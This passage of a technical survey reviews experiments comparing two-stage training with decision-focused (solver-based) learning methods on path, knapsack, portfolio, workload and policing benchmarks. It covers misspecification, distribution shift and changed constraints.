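In theory, solver-based training should help most when the model cannot represent the true costs. Researchers mostly test this on synthetic data, because they can control how far the model is from the truth. The test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, and the constraints stay the same.

### A synthetic test with adjustable misspecification

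Elmachtoub and Grigas introduced the most widely used test along with SPO+. Each example has five features drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. In the version that Lee and colleagues use, road j on the 5-by-5 grid then costs

c_j = [((z_j + 3)/3.5)^deg + 1]·ε_j, with z_j = (Bx)_j/√5.

B is a random table of zeros and ones that determines which features affect which road, deg is the degree of the polynomial, and ε_j is optional noise. The cost predictor is linear, so it can match the true costs exactly at degree 1, but the true relation becomes less linear as the degree increases.

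For a road that depends on two or three of the features, z has a standard deviation of about 0.7. Without noise, such a road has these costs:

| | z = −0.7 | z = 0 | z = 0.7 | z = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 2 | 1.43 | 1.73 | 2.12 | 2.58 |
| Degree 8 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 2.56 | 7.24 |

A straight line fits the degree 2 costs well. At degree 8, most roads cost nearly the same and a few cost several times more. A least-squares fit depends mainly on those few high-cost roads because they produce the largest errors, even though a good path would avoid them.

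Lee and colleagues report normalised regret, which divides the total regret over the whole test set by the total optimal cost. Mandi and colleagues calculate a percentage for each test problem and average the results. If the best routes for two trips cost 10 and 100, and the traveller overpays by 1 on each, the first measure gives 2/110, or 1.8%, and the second gives 5.5%. Mandi and colleagues also leave out the division by 3.5. Without it, a typical road at degree 8 costs about 3⁸ = 6,561, so the constant 1 added to each cost hardly matters, whereas with it the 1 makes up most of the cost and dilutes the regret. The percentages from the two papers are therefore not comparable, but we can still compare how the methods rank.

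### Regret as the degree rises

Lee and colleagues trained linear predictors on 1,000 examples, with 500 more for validation and 500 for testing, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The two problems were shortest paths on the grid and a knapsack with 100 items and a capacity of half the items' total weight. The table gives average normalised regret, in per cent, for the experiments without noise.

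| Training method | Paths, deg 2 | Paths, deg 4 | Paths, deg 8 | Knapsack, deg 2 | Knapsack, deg 4 | Knapsack, deg 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage (MSE) | 0.135 | 1.97 | 15.4 | 0.351 | 0.922 | 2.29 |
| SPO+ | 0.120 | 0.761 | 4.40 | 0.291 | 0.381 | 0.763 |
| Fenchel-Young with noise | 0.177 | 0.946 | 5.24 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 1.06 |
| Blackbox differentiation | 0.509 | 2.13 | 14.8 | 1.85 | 0.910 | 1.08 |
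| LAVA | 0.104 | 0.851 | 6.19 | 0.438 | 0.478 | 1.35 |
| PEAR | 0.104 | 0.774 | 4.25 | 0.287 | 0.315 | 0.437 |

At degree 2 on paths, the regrets of SPO+ and two-stage training differ by 0.015 percentage points, less than the standard deviation across seeds (about 0.04). The ratio of two-stage regret to SPO+ regret grows with the degree, as the theory of misspecification predicts. On paths it is 1.1, 2.6, 2.9 and 3.5 at degrees 2, 4, 6 and 8, and in the knapsack it grows from 1.2 to 3.0.

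At degree 8, two-stage training has much lower regret on the knapsack problem than on the path problem. One likely reason is that a knapsack should contain the highest-value items, which a least-squares fit follows most closely.

Calling the solver during training does not by itself guarantee better results than two-stage training. Blackbox differentiation did about as badly as two-stage training on the path test, and on the degree 2 knapsack its regret was five times higher. Lee and colleagues ran the competing methods with recommended settings, without tuning them for each problem. Mandi and colleagues did tune them, and in their version of the path test blackbox differentiation beat two-stage training at degree 8.

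PEAR is sensitive to settings too. Its regret on degree 8 paths is 4.2% with the default smoothing penalty of 0.1, but 9.4% with a penalty of 0.01 and 6.9% with a penalty of 1. PEAR's lead over SPO+ on these paths is only 0.15 percentage points, so the choice of penalty matters far more than which of the two methods is used. Its lead is larger on the knapsack, but SPO+ reached the 600-second training limit at every degree and might have improved with more time.

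On paths, two-stage training took under 10 seconds, PEAR 24 to 38 seconds and SPO+ 42 to 49 seconds.

### Noise, buildings and shares

Lee and colleagues also added noise to the degree 8 costs by multiplying each one by a random factor. With factors between 0.5 and 1.5, regret on paths rose to 20.7% for two-stage training, 10.5% for SPO+ and 10.4% for both PEAR and the Fenchel-Young loss. The gap between two-stage training and PEAR stayed at 10 to 11 percentage points, but the ratio of their regrets fell from 3.6 to 2.

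The random factor averages 1, so the noise doesn't change the expected costs or the best route given the features, although Lee and colleagues describe it as a test of robustness to misspecification. It mostly adds regret that no predictor could avoid, which makes all the methods look worse and more alike. On the knapsack, the same noise raised regret to 3.2% for two-stage training and 1.6% for PEAR.

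The gains on real data are smaller and less certain. One dataset lists the construction cost and sale price of 372 buildings. The predictor forecasts the sale prices, and the solver picks which buildings to construct on a budget of 40% of the total construction cost. Average regret was 1.22% for two-stage training, 0.72% for SPO+ and 0.51% for PEAR, but the standard deviations across seeds were 0.57 to 0.89 points, as large as the differences. Blackbox differentiation had a regret of 12%.

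The other test on real data involves choosing portfolios of large American companies' shares between 2010 and 2024. The predictor forecasts returns over the next 21 trading days, and the solver balances them against risk. Regret was 90.8% for two-stage training and 85.4% for PEAR, with standard deviations of 2 and 7 points. No method came close to the best portfolios in hindsight, as expected for share prices. PEAR's portfolios gained 184% on average over the test period, against 89% for two-stage training, but PEAR's gain varied by 86 points between seeds. The test period came after the training period, so market conditions had probably changed somewhat, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that change from that of the training method.

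### Eleven methods on seven problems

The inventors of one of the competing methods ran these experiments. Mandi and colleagues made a broader comparison for their survey, whose journal version appeared in 2024. They tested two-stage training and ten solver-based methods on seven problems, tuned each method on validation data and repeated the final runs ten times.

The ten methods included SPO+, blackbox differentiation, the Fenchel-Young loss, quadratic smoothing and implicit maximum likelihood estimation (I-MLE), which is related to blackbox differentiation but adds random noise. Four others store past decisions and call the solver for only 5% of the training examples. Three of these use ranking losses, which train the predictor to order the stored decisions as the true costs do. The fourth uses a contrastive loss, which only requires the best decision to have a lower predicted cost than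 the other stored ones. The last method differentiates the optimality conditions of a relaxed problem, much as quadratic smoothing does.

| Problem | Two-stage training | Strongest solver-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Grid paths, with noise | best at degree 1, level with SPO+ at degree 2, behind at higher degrees | I-MLE at degree 4, Fenchel-Young at 6 and 8 |
| Synthetic portfolios | close to the best | SPO+; ranking and contrastive losses at degree 16 |
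| Warcraft maps | clearly the worst | listwise ranking, SPO+, contrastive |
| Scheduling of machines by electricity price | ahead of four methods | Fenchel-Young, SPO+, I-MLE, contrastive |
| Knapsack based on electricity prices | in the middle | smoothing at low capacity, blackbox at higher capacities |
| Matching of scientific articles | close to most methods in two of three versions | I-MLE, smoothing |
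| Choosing a subset of items | not tested, because the data contain no costs | smoothing and I-MLE, by a small margin |

As the theory predicts, two-stage training did best on the grid paths at degree 1, where the linear model is correct. SPO+ was slightly worse there, and the other solver-based methods were much worse.

No solver-based method was best on every problem. Blackbox differentiation, I-MLE, the Fenchel-Young loss and smoothing all did worse than two-stage training on the portfolio problem, where a limit on risk makes one constraint quadratic. Smoothing was among the strongest methods on the article-matching problem but did badly on the scheduling problem, probably because a fractional schedule is a poor approximation of an integer one. Mandi and colleagues found SPO+ the most consistent method, though it was often not the best.

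The size of the gain therefore depends on picking a method that suits the problem. An engineer can find that method only by trying several, which can be slow. On the scheduling problem, one pass through the training data took almost 100 times as long with SPO+, blackbox differentiation, I-MLE or Fenchel-Young as with mean squared error.

A method can rank above the others and still perform poorly, as happened on the matching problem. There, the predictor estimates which articles cite each other, and the solver pairs them up, subject to rules on how many pairs must come from the same field. Every method had a regret above 80%, so even the best one missed most of the value of the optimal pairing.

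### A comparison with small neural networks

That survey used linear predictors for five of its seven problems. Mandi and colleagues note that a network with several layers could predict the grid costs more accurately, but they chose a simple model to see how the methods cope with imperfect predictions. In *Benchmarking PtO and PnO Methods in the Predictive Combinatorial Optimization Regime*, Geng, Ruan and colleagues (2023) used networks with two layers of 32 units and compared two-stage training with ten solver-based methods on eight problems. They conclude that solver-based training is better on seven.

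In that count, solver-based training wins whenever at least one of its methods beats the two-stage baseline. Geng and colleagues report regret for seven problems, which give 67 pairings of a problem with a solver-based method. The solver-based method had lower regret than two-stage training in only 29 of them, so an engineer who picked a method at random would have done worse than the baseline more often than not.

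| Problem | Two-stage regret (%) | SPO+ regret (%) | Lowest solver-based regret (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, synthetic | 6.60 | 6.22 | 6.03 |
| Knapsack, electricity prices | 8.75 | 8.41 | 8.08 |
| Scheduling, electricity prices | 1.79 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Advertising budget | 20.3 | 5.56 | 5.56 |
| Choosing the top items | 0.11 | 160 | 0.17 |
| Matching of articles | 93.0 | 93.3 | 91.0 |

On both knapsacks and the scheduling problem, the best method improved on two-stage training by less than 0.7 points, a smaller gain than the linear predictors showed at high degrees. In the top-items problem, the values follow a cubic curve, which a small network can fit, and two-stage training beat every solver-based method. SPO+ did much better on the advertising problem, where the network forecasts how likely each website is to reach each user and the solver divides a budget between the websites.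 It cut the regret by almost three-quarters. The expected gain is therefore smaller with a flexible model, but it can still be large on some problems.

Pretraining helped some of the weaker methods. Geng and colleagues trained the network on mean squared error for 150 passes over the data, then switched to solver-based training for another 150. This improved blackbox differentiation on four of seven datasets, and a simplified version of that method on five, compared with solver-based training alone. In some cases the combination also beat two-stage training.

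For the eighth problem, a finance company supplied records of advertising campaigns that combined text messages, phone calls and app notifications. Each user had received only one combination, so their responses to the others were unknown, and only methods that train without true costs could be used. The best of these raised the estimated increase in customers from 0.069 to 0.135, but the test set contained only six problems.

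Newer papers mostly test new methods on the same set of problems. *PolyStepOR* (Nguyen, Gust and Le, 2026), for example, uses the survey's benchmarks to test a method that needs neither gradients nor the best decision for each training example. The method makes small changes to the network's weights, runs the solver after each change, and moves the weights in the directions that lowered the true cost. The paper reports strong results without tuning the method for each problem.

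### Warcraft maps

The Warcraft benchmark is older than these comparisons, and its best-known result comes from a test against an image network without a solver. The network with a solver found a cheapest path on 94% to 96% of unseen maps, and the one without did far worse. Vlastelica and colleagues found the same pattern in two other tasks. In one, the input was the flags of several countries and the network had to output the shortest tour of their capitals. It found the right tour for 97% to 99% of new sets of flags with a solver, and for at most 2% without one.

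These experiments show that a solver is useful, but a two-stage predictor also uses one. *Casper* (2026), which still uses the Warcraft maps, notes that the solver in such systems chooses the path and the network learns only the costs. Dijkstra's algorithm therefore accounts for much of a high score.

Mandi and colleagues added the missing two-stage predictor, a network trained with mean squared error on the true cost of every cell, and ran Dijkstra's algorithm on its predictions. All eight solver-based methods that they could run on the maps had much lower regret. The gap grew with map size, which they attribute to the larger number of cells. They tested each method on maps of the size it was trained on, so the results do not show how well the methods generalise to other map sizes.

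The size of the gap is surprising because the costs look easy to learn. Each type of terrain has a fixed cost and a visible appearance, so a good enough network could predict every cost exactly, and two-stage training should then do well. But the network was a shortened version of a standard image model, and its training was limited. Even a model that could fit the costs may make errors in practice, and the training loss then influences where they occur.

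Other results on the maps are harder to compare. *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms* (2022) reports that, on the largest maps, two solver-based methods produced paths that cost about 1% more than the cheapest. *AAC* (2026) trained a network partly on true costs and found a cheapest path on 85% of small maps, compared with 96% in the original paper. But it used at most 2,400 training maps per run, while Vlastelica and colleagues had 10,000, so the difference doesn't show which loss is better.

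### What a fixed generator leaves out

In these tests, the gain from solver-based training grows as the model becomes more misspecified, but the researchers chose how misspecified it was. A firm that found its costs were strongly curved could instead add polynomial terms or use a larger network. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, two-stage training did better than SPO+ once the model included the right terms. The 15.4% regret at degree 8 therefore comes from two-stage training with a deliberately poor model.

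Like the theoretical bounds, the tests measure an average over the training distribution, so they say nothing about rare conditions becoming common.

Lee and colleagues also measured the average squared error of each predicted road cost at degree 2 on the grid. It was below 0.005 for two-stage training, 0.01 for PEAR, 0.31 for SPO+ and 1.78 for the Fenchel-Young loss. Always predicting the average cost of each road would give an error of about 0.12. SPO+ and the Fenchel-Young loss therefore predicted road costs less accurately than these averages would, even though both had regret below 0.2%.

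In this benchmark, such errors have no effect, because every trip runs from the same corner to the opposite one. Real deliveries have different stops each day. Mandi and colleagues give Amazon's delivery routes as an example, and say it is an open problem how a model trained to minimise regret on one problem performs on similar problems. Lee and colleagues have since run such tests with changed constraints.

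## Experiments that change the inputs or the cost distribution

The benchmarks discussed so far draw training and test data from the same source. Few studies deliberately make the two differ. Most of those compare a new, more robust method with plain decision-focused learning, but don't include a two-stage predictor trained on the same data. These comparisons are better evidence of how much worse decision-focused learning performs under a shift than of whether it still beats two-stage training. In all the studies below, the feasible decisions are the same in training and test.

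### Computing workloads from another year and another task

3D-Learning, by Wen and colleagues, contains the most direct test, which concerns a data centre that runs a language model. The operator must reserve computing capacity for each time slot before knowing how many requests will arrive. A neural network forecasts the workload in tokens, the word fragments that the model reads and writes, and the solver sets the capacity. If the capacity is too low, some answers are shortened or refused, and if it is too high, idle machines still draw about a third as much power as active ones.

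This problem is more like the newsvendor's than the traveller's, because the cost is not linear in the unknown workload. Service quality grows logarithmically with the share of demand the operator covers, so half the required capacity gives 79% of the full value and a tenth gives 36%. If the workload were known, the best capacity would equal it, so the solver does little more than return the forecast. The main effect of decision-focused training is to penalise underestimates more than overestimates.

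Wen and colleagues trained every model on 751 sequences of 28 time slots from 2023, taken from a conversation service on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They tested the models on new sequences from the same source and on six other datasets from a coding service, from 2024, or from mixtures. The table gives normalised regret as a percentage. The distance column gives the Wasserstein distance from the training data, and the two robust columns are explained below.

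| Test data | Distance | Plain decision-focused | Robust (KL) | Robust (Wasserstein) | 3D-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations 2023 | 0.0001 | 13.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Conversations 2024 | 0.096 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| Code 2023 | 0.146 | 39.9 | 29.7 | 30.9 | 22.1 |
| Code 2024 | 0.101 | 61.0 | 45.6 | 62.7 | 27.8 |
| Code 2023 and code 2024 | 0.157 | 68.3 | 50.7 | 68.9 | 31.4 |
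| Code 2023 and conversations 2024 | 0.136 | 17.9 | 12.1 | 16.8 | 7.0 |
| Code 2024 and conversations 2024 | 0.069 | 43.6 | 30.7 | 39.8 | 18.1 |

Plain decision-focused learning had a regret of 13% on familiar data and 61% on coding requests from 2024. If we ignore energy costs, an operator who reserved only 11% of the necessary capacity in every slot would also have a regret of 61%.

Distance from the training data is a poor predictor of how much regret rises, as the theory of decision-focused distances suggests. The 2024 conversations and the 2024 coding requests are about equally far from the training data, yet regret fell slightly on the conversations and rose almost fivefold on the coding requests. Regret on the mixture of the two coding datasets is also higher than on either dataset alone. Pooling alone could not produce that, so the merging probably changed the sequences themselves.

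These shifts combine several changes that the experiment can't separate. A coding service has different workloads, and the relationship between its recent workload and the next hour's may also differ. The experiment also doesn't include a plain two-stage predictor, so it doesn't show whether ordinary training on squared error would have performed better or worse under these shifts.

### Worst-case shifts, measured by the decision

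A firm would like to know before deployment which distribution shift would hurt it most. Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024) pointed out in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* that earlier searches for the worst shift used prediction accuracy, which can identify the wrong shift when the predictions are used to make a decision.

One example is an emergency department with a limited supply of a treatment and two types of patient. Outcomes for the first type are very noisy, but these patients almost never need the treatment. Outcomes for the second type are easier to predict, but their need for the treatment varies a lot. Prediction error is highest when the department fills up with the first type, but it then hardly matters who gets the treatment. Decision quality falls more when the second type becomes common.

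Patients who arrive on the same day also tend to be alike, for example during a wave of respiratory illness. Ren and colleagues therefore let both the frequency of each kind of day and the mix of patients within a day shift, each within its own limit. Finding the worst combination of shifts is hard because the treatment of one patient depends on who else is there. They prove that a reformulation of the problem has diminishing returns, a property called DR-submodularity, which allows an efficient approximate search. On real data, the worst shift for one measure often differed greatly from the worst shift for another.

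That study evaluates a model that is already trained, and its shifts only reweight recorded patients. Distributionally robust decision-focused learning goes a step further and trains the predictor against the worst shift:

min over f of max over P in B of E_P[cost of the decision w(f(x)) under the true c].

B is the ambiguity set, the set of test distributions that the engineer wants to guard against. Its size, called the budget, matters a great deal. In the earlier example of a tunnel that floods, decision-focused training chose route A in both rain and snow, which is wrong only in snow, and two-stage training always chose route B, which is wrong only in rain. Suppose the set B contains every mix of weather in which no type of day is more than C times as common as in training. The table gives the excess regret per trip under the worst such mix.

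| C | A in rain and snow | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 |

With a small budget, robust training would lead to the same choices as plain decision-focused learning. Above a C of about 3.3, it would always lead to choosing B, which would be 0.1 worse per trip if the weather doesn't change.

### How a diffusion model searches for the worst case

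Most robust methods use one of two ambiguity sets. The first limits the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how strongly one distribution reweights another. Its distributions can make rare training examples common but cannot include anything absent from the training data, such as snow if no training day had any. The second limits the Wasserstein distance, which lets examples move to new values, but finding the exact worst case is then usually intractable for neural networks. Wen and colleagues argue that the usual approximations are too pessimistic.

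They instead use a diffusion model, a neural network that generates data by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Engineers train it by adding noise to real examples and penalising its errors in removing that noise.

1. Train a diffusion model on the recorded data. Each example contains both the features and the workload that followed, so generated examples can change the relation between them as well as the inputs.
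2. Generate examples and calculate what the current predictor's decisions would cost on each.
3. Adjust the last 10 of the 500 noise-removal steps so that high-cost examples become more likely. An algorithm from reinforcement learning, proximal policy optimisation, does this with the decision cost as its reward.
4. Keep the generated data realistic by penalising the model's noise-removal error on the real training data. The penalty gets heavier whenever the error exceeds the budget ε, and lighter when it does not.
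5. Generate a new dataset, train the predictor on it with the decision loss, and return to the second step.

A model with a low denoising error still covers the training data, but it may also generate examples unlike any in that data. The theorem that connects this error to a KL divergence includes a constant that the budget ε does not control, so ε does not set an exact limit on the shift.

### What robust training gained

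3D-Learning had the lowest regret on all seven datasets, averaging 16.4%, compared with 36.3% for plain decision-focused learning, 26.1% for the KL method and 33.5% for the Wasserstein method. When noise was added to the test data with the largest distance, its regret was about 47% of plain decision-focused learning's.

3D-Learning cut regret by 60% on new data from the training source and by 55% on average over the six shifted datasets. A method that gave up performance on familiar data for robustness would gain less on that data, or even lose, so protection against shifts may not be the main reason for the improvement. The training set was small, and the generated examples may have helped the network to learn. A result from simple data augmentation supports this explanation. Adding copies of the training data with 5% of the values set to zero brought average regret down to 27.7%, almost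 as low as with the KL method.

The closest thing to a test of decision-focused against two-stage training compares 3D-Learning with a variant that uses mean squared error instead of the decision loss. The decision-focused version was 6.1% better on average, but slightly worse on both conversation datasets and on the mixture of coding data, which is the farthest from the training data. In this application, the choice of training data mattered much more than whether the loss included the decision.

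Wen and colleagues chose the budget and the other methods' settings by average performance over several validation datasets. A firm facing an unfamiliar shift may have no such data. Regret was lowest at a budget of about 0.03. It rose with smaller budgets because the generated data stayed too close to the training data, and with larger ones because the predictor was trained for conditions that never occurred.

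### Noisy features and changing markets

Features can also be wrong when a decision has to be made, for instance because a traffic sensor is faulty. In *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026) train against the worst disturbance of the features within a limit, replacing regret with a convex loss much as SPO+ does. They report more stable training and consistently better decisions on new data than with the standard method. They also prove necessary conditions for the robust version to outperform the standard one.

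3D-Learning applies robustness only during training and uses an ordinary solver afterwards. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) makes the decision itself robust. A network forecasts several scenarios and a radius around them, and the solver picks the portfolio with the best worst-case performance over the distributions within that radius. The radius changes with market conditions, so the investor can be more cautious in some periods than in others.

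Guo tested this on shares in 20 large American companies, using data from 2018 to 2026. The portfolio returned 26.3% a year and grew to 1.61 times its starting value, which implies a test period of about two years. It beat an equal split between the shares, a predict-then-optimise system, and a robust method whose uncertainty set was based on past returns. Market conditions change over such a period, but Guo did not control how, and the comparison does not isolate plain decision-focused learning.

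### Bad days within the training distribution

Two other methods target rare, high-cost outcomes, but neither was tested under a real shift. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) minimises tail regret, the average regret over the worst 10% of cases, known technically as conditional value at risk (CVaR). This is closely related to robust training, because tail regret equals the highest average regret that can result from reweighting the recorded examples so that none becomes more than ten times as common. Low tail regret therefore protects against bad days becoming more frequent, but not against conditions that were never recorded.

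Their method, RESTRO, multiplies each training example's SPO+ subgradient by a weight

1 / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ/η − 1))),

where ℓ is the example's loss, η is the 90th percentile of the losses in the current batch, and β sets how sharply the weight changes. With β = 10, a loss 20% above the threshold gets a weight of 0.88 and a loss 20% below gets 0.12. The solver stays the same, both in training and afterwards.

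The tail of regret differs from the tail of cost. Suppose route A always takes 30 minutes, while route B takes 40 minutes on nine days out of ten and 5 minutes on the tenth. Someone who wants to avoid long trips takes A. But A's regret is 25 minutes on the tenth day, while B's is never more than 10, so minimising tail regret favours B. The 3D-Learning objective, as written, searches for high costs, which may come from conditions that are bad whatever the operator does.

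RESTRO's experiments use 800 training examples and 1,000 test examples from the same generator. In one version, all costs follow the usual benchmark formula. In the other, some coefficients occasionally take unfavourable values. In the path problem, for example, certain roads cost a tenth of the usual amount on 80% of days and three times the usual amount on the rest, so they are cheaper on average but risky. The table gives tail regret.

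| Problem | Two-stage (MSE) | SPO+ | RESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, usual costs | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Paths, some risky roads | 5.36 | 11.04 | 5.07 |
| Knapsack, usual costs | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Knapsack, some risky items | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.07 |
| Portfolio, some risky shares | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

SPO+ beats two-stage training on the usual costs, but its tail regret is twice that of two-stage training on path and knapsack problems with risky options. Mandi, Berden and colleagues attribute this to equal weighting, which gives a low average regret but leaves the rare bad cases uncorrected. Another possible explanation is the skewness problem from the theory of SPO+. Suppose an ordinary road always costs 1, while a risky road costs 0.2 on 80% of days and 6 on the others, or 1.36 on average. SPO+ favours the risky road because it is cheaper on most days. Training with mean squared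 error favours the ordinary road, which has both the lower average regret (0.64 against 1) and the lower tail regret (0.8 against 5). The published results cover only tail regret, so they don't show which explanation is right.

The other method replaces the point forecast with a distribution. In *Gen-DFL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a generative model produces many possible cost vectors for each input, and the solver minimises the average cost over the worst share α of them. This is worst-case planning when α is close to 0 and ordinary minimisation of expected cost when α = 1. Training combines a decision loss with a term that keeps the generated costs close to the recorded ones. Each input has only one recorded cost vector, so a second model, fitted once and then held fixed, supplies the distribution needed to estimate regret.

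The main comparison uses noisy data and α = 1, so it measures average regret, given here in per cent.

| Problem | Two-stage | SPO+ | Gen-DFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, degree 2 | 10.1 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Paths, degree 8 | 45.8 | 81.8 | 13.4 |
| Knapsack, degree 4 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 15.2 |
| Portfolio, degree 8 | 16.2 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Scheduling by electricity price | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Hospital beds for COVID-19 patients | 18.5 | 17.9 | 16.9 |

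SPO+ had lower regret than two-stage training in 9 of the 14 settings. The five exceptions, all path or knapsack problems, show that high noise can remove the advantage of plain decision-focused learning even without a shift. Some of the knapsack and hospital differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

If the path cost is linear, as in the original benchmark, only average costs matter, so Gen-DFL's large gain on the path problem must come from better estimates of those averages. Wang and colleagues themselves describe the competing methods' predictors as less expressive. In the portfolio problem, models trained on the worst half of outcomes did better on bad outcomes than models trained on all outcomes, and the gap grew as the evaluation became stricter. All of these outcomes came from the training distribution, and Wen and colleagues likewise class Gen-DFL as a method for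 handling risk without distribution shift.

### The price of robustness

In a fixed model class, protecting against bad conditions usually worsens performance in normal ones, as in the tunnel example. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates this with yes-or-no decisions that become unsafe beyond a threshold. A policy trained only on safe examples outputs yes for all of them, and still outputs yes when the test inputs move into the unsafe region. A robust policy switches to no before the threshold. This loses some value on training examples near the threshold but leads to far fewer unsafe decisions after the shift.

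The larger experiments show that protection reduces performance on familiar data only slightly, but they are not well suited to measuring this loss. 3D-Learning did better than plain decision-focused learning on familiar data, possibly because of the extra training examples. RESTRO matched SPO+ on the usual costs because tuning mostly selected a small β, which weights all examples nearly equally and so removes most of the protection. The tables omit average regret for the experiments with risky options, where the loss should appear.

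3D-Learning took 4,900 seconds to train and used 6.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, while plain decision-focused learning took 2,100 seconds and used less than 35 megabytes. Once trained, the two ran at the same speed. RESTRO took about as long to train as SPO+. Guo's method and Gen-DFL have to solve a harder optimisation problem for every decision, which may make them too slow for systems that have to respond quickly.

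### Costs that change while the system runs

A system that keeps receiving data can also adapt. The two online methods of Capitaine and colleagues update the predictor after every decision, once the true costs are known. During training, both methods smooth the optimisation problem with a penalty that keeps the solution away from the edges of the feasible set. They use the exact solver to make decisions.

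The first algorithm, DF-FTPL, refits the predictor after each round to the sum of all past smoothed losses, plus a random perturbation that keeps it from committing too strongly to one solution. It suits cases where a single model does well throughout. The second, DF-OGD, uses only the loss from the latest round. It finds a model that would have done well in that round, picks a random point between the current model and that one, and takes a gradient step using the gradient at that point. Because it doesn't refit to old data, it can follow the best model as it changes over time.

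For DF-FTPL, the average extra cost compared with the best fixed model shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4) over T rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many. For DF-OGD, the comparison is with the best model for each round, and the rate is roughly

((1 + P)/T)^(1/4),

where P is the total distance that the near-best model moves from round to round. If the best model moves by the same amount in every round, P grows in proportion to T and the bound never shrinks. Both bounds also include the error of the optimisation routine that finds the near-best model. For a neural network, nobody can guarantee that this error is small.

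In the simulation, the system picks one of several items in each of 5,000 rounds. The costs are a highly curved function of the features, but the predictor is linear. Averaged over 10 runs, both algorithms had lower costs than online versions of two-stage training and SPO+, though their prediction errors were larger.

This is weaker evidence about drift than it seems. In each round, the hidden parameters behind the costs are half a fixed vector and half new random noise. If the noise is independent between rounds, as the formula suggests, the parameters vary around a fixed centre and the distribution of features and costs is the same in every round. The result therefore mostly confirms that decision-focused learning helps when the model is badly misspecified, as Capitaine and colleagues also conclude.

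### Detecting when a decision is out of date

Updating after every round is not always possible. Changing police districts, for example, means moving staff and command structures. Zheng and colleagues turned their proposal to monitor regret into a statistical test called RADAR, published in August 2026.

The planner's objective may include trade-offs that nobody wrote down, such as how much an even workload matters compared with fast response. RADAR first looks for the trade-offs under which the old plan was closest to optimal on the old data. It then splits the recent data at random into two halves, using the first to find the best new plan and the second to compare the costs of the old and new plans. The halves must be separate because a plan chosen on some data looks better on that data than it really is. RADAR raises an alarm if the old plan's extra cost is significantly above a tolerance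 that the user sets.

One experiment uses pictures of clothes, shoes and accessories to represent demand in a shop that must divide its capacity between the three groups. A harmless change replaces some kinds of clothing with others, so the pictures change but each group's share stays the same. A harmful change alters the shares so that a different division becomes better, while the cost of the old one hardly changes. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm over 50 repetitions.

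| Change (strength) | RADAR | Test of average features | Test of whole distribution | Test of the plan's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (0.3) | 4% | 44% | 90% | 4% |
| Harmless (0.9) | 6% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Harmful (0.6) | 38% | 4% | 28% | 10% |
| Harmful (0.9) | 68% | 14% | 66% | 4% |

The ordinary shift tests flag large harmless changes almost every time. Monitoring the cost of the plan avoids these false alarms but misses the harmful change, because the old plan still costs about the same even though a better one has become available. RADAR does well at both avoiding false alarms and detecting harmful changes, although it still misses a third of the strong harmful ones.

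Zheng and colleagues also applied the test to Atlanta, where the police used the same division of 78 patrol areas into six zones from December 2011 to March 2019. RADAR first raised an alarm in June 2016 and kept raising it afterwards. An ordinary change detector raised one at every check from the beginning, which would not have helped a planner. The plan that replaced the old zones in 2019 reduced the workload imbalance by 43% and response times for urgent calls by 5.8%, so a better plan existed. This is a single case that the researchers analysed in hindsight.

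The test may not raise an alarm even when the plan is no longer good. It depends on having the right form of objective, so if the department cared about something the model leaves out, the estimated regret may differ from the real regret. Sometimes several trade-offs also explain the old plan equally well but imply different conclusions about whether it is still adequate, and then more data cannot settle the question.

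RADAR tests one fixed plan, but its data split could also work for a cost predictor, which leads to a different decision for each input. An engineer could train two new predictors on half of the recent data, one with mean squared error and one through the solver, and compare their decisions with the old predictor's on the other half. This would also compare two-stage with decision-focused training, which most of the experiments above don't do.

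## Experiments that change the constraints

Lee and colleagues included a two-stage predictor, which most of the shift studies leave out. They trained two-stage and solver-based predictors under one set of constraints and tested them all under another, without retraining. The relation between features and costs stayed the same. The path and knapsack tests used the linear predictors from their benchmark experiments, with five random seeds. A third test changed the rules for the share portfolios.

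### A new direction across the grid

In training, every trip on the 5-by-5 grid runs from the top left corner to the bottom right. The test trips follow the other diagonal. The paper describes this change inconsistently. Its main text says that the origin and destination swap places, one part of the appendix says the trips run from bottom left to top right, and a summary table there gives the reverse direction. If a road costs the same both ways, the two appendix versions are the same test, while a literal swap would only reverse the training routes and leave regret unchanged. The results therefore fit the appendix better.

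The table gives normalised regret in the new direction, in per cent.

| Training method | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage (MSE) | 0.14 | 1.95 | 6.53 | 14.0 |
| PEAR | 0.32 | 3.63 | 7.07 | 21.4 |
| Blackbox differentiation | 3.59 | 8.95 | 22.6 | 31.1 |
| Fenchel-Young with noise | 9.38 | 21.1 | 23.4 | 32.3 |
| SPO+ | 9.38 | 22.1 | 29.0 | 43.4 |
| LAVA | 16.8 | 45.0 | 78.7 | 123.4 |

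Two-stage training does about as well as it did in the old direction, where its regret at degree 8 was 15.4%. SPO+'s regret rises from 4.4% to 43.4%, and LAVA's routes cost more than twice as much as the cheapest ones.

At degree 2, SPO+ and two-stage training had about the same regret in the old direction, but in the new one the regret of SPO+ was 67 times higher. A poor model can't be the reason, because a linear model fits the degree 2 costs almost perfectly.

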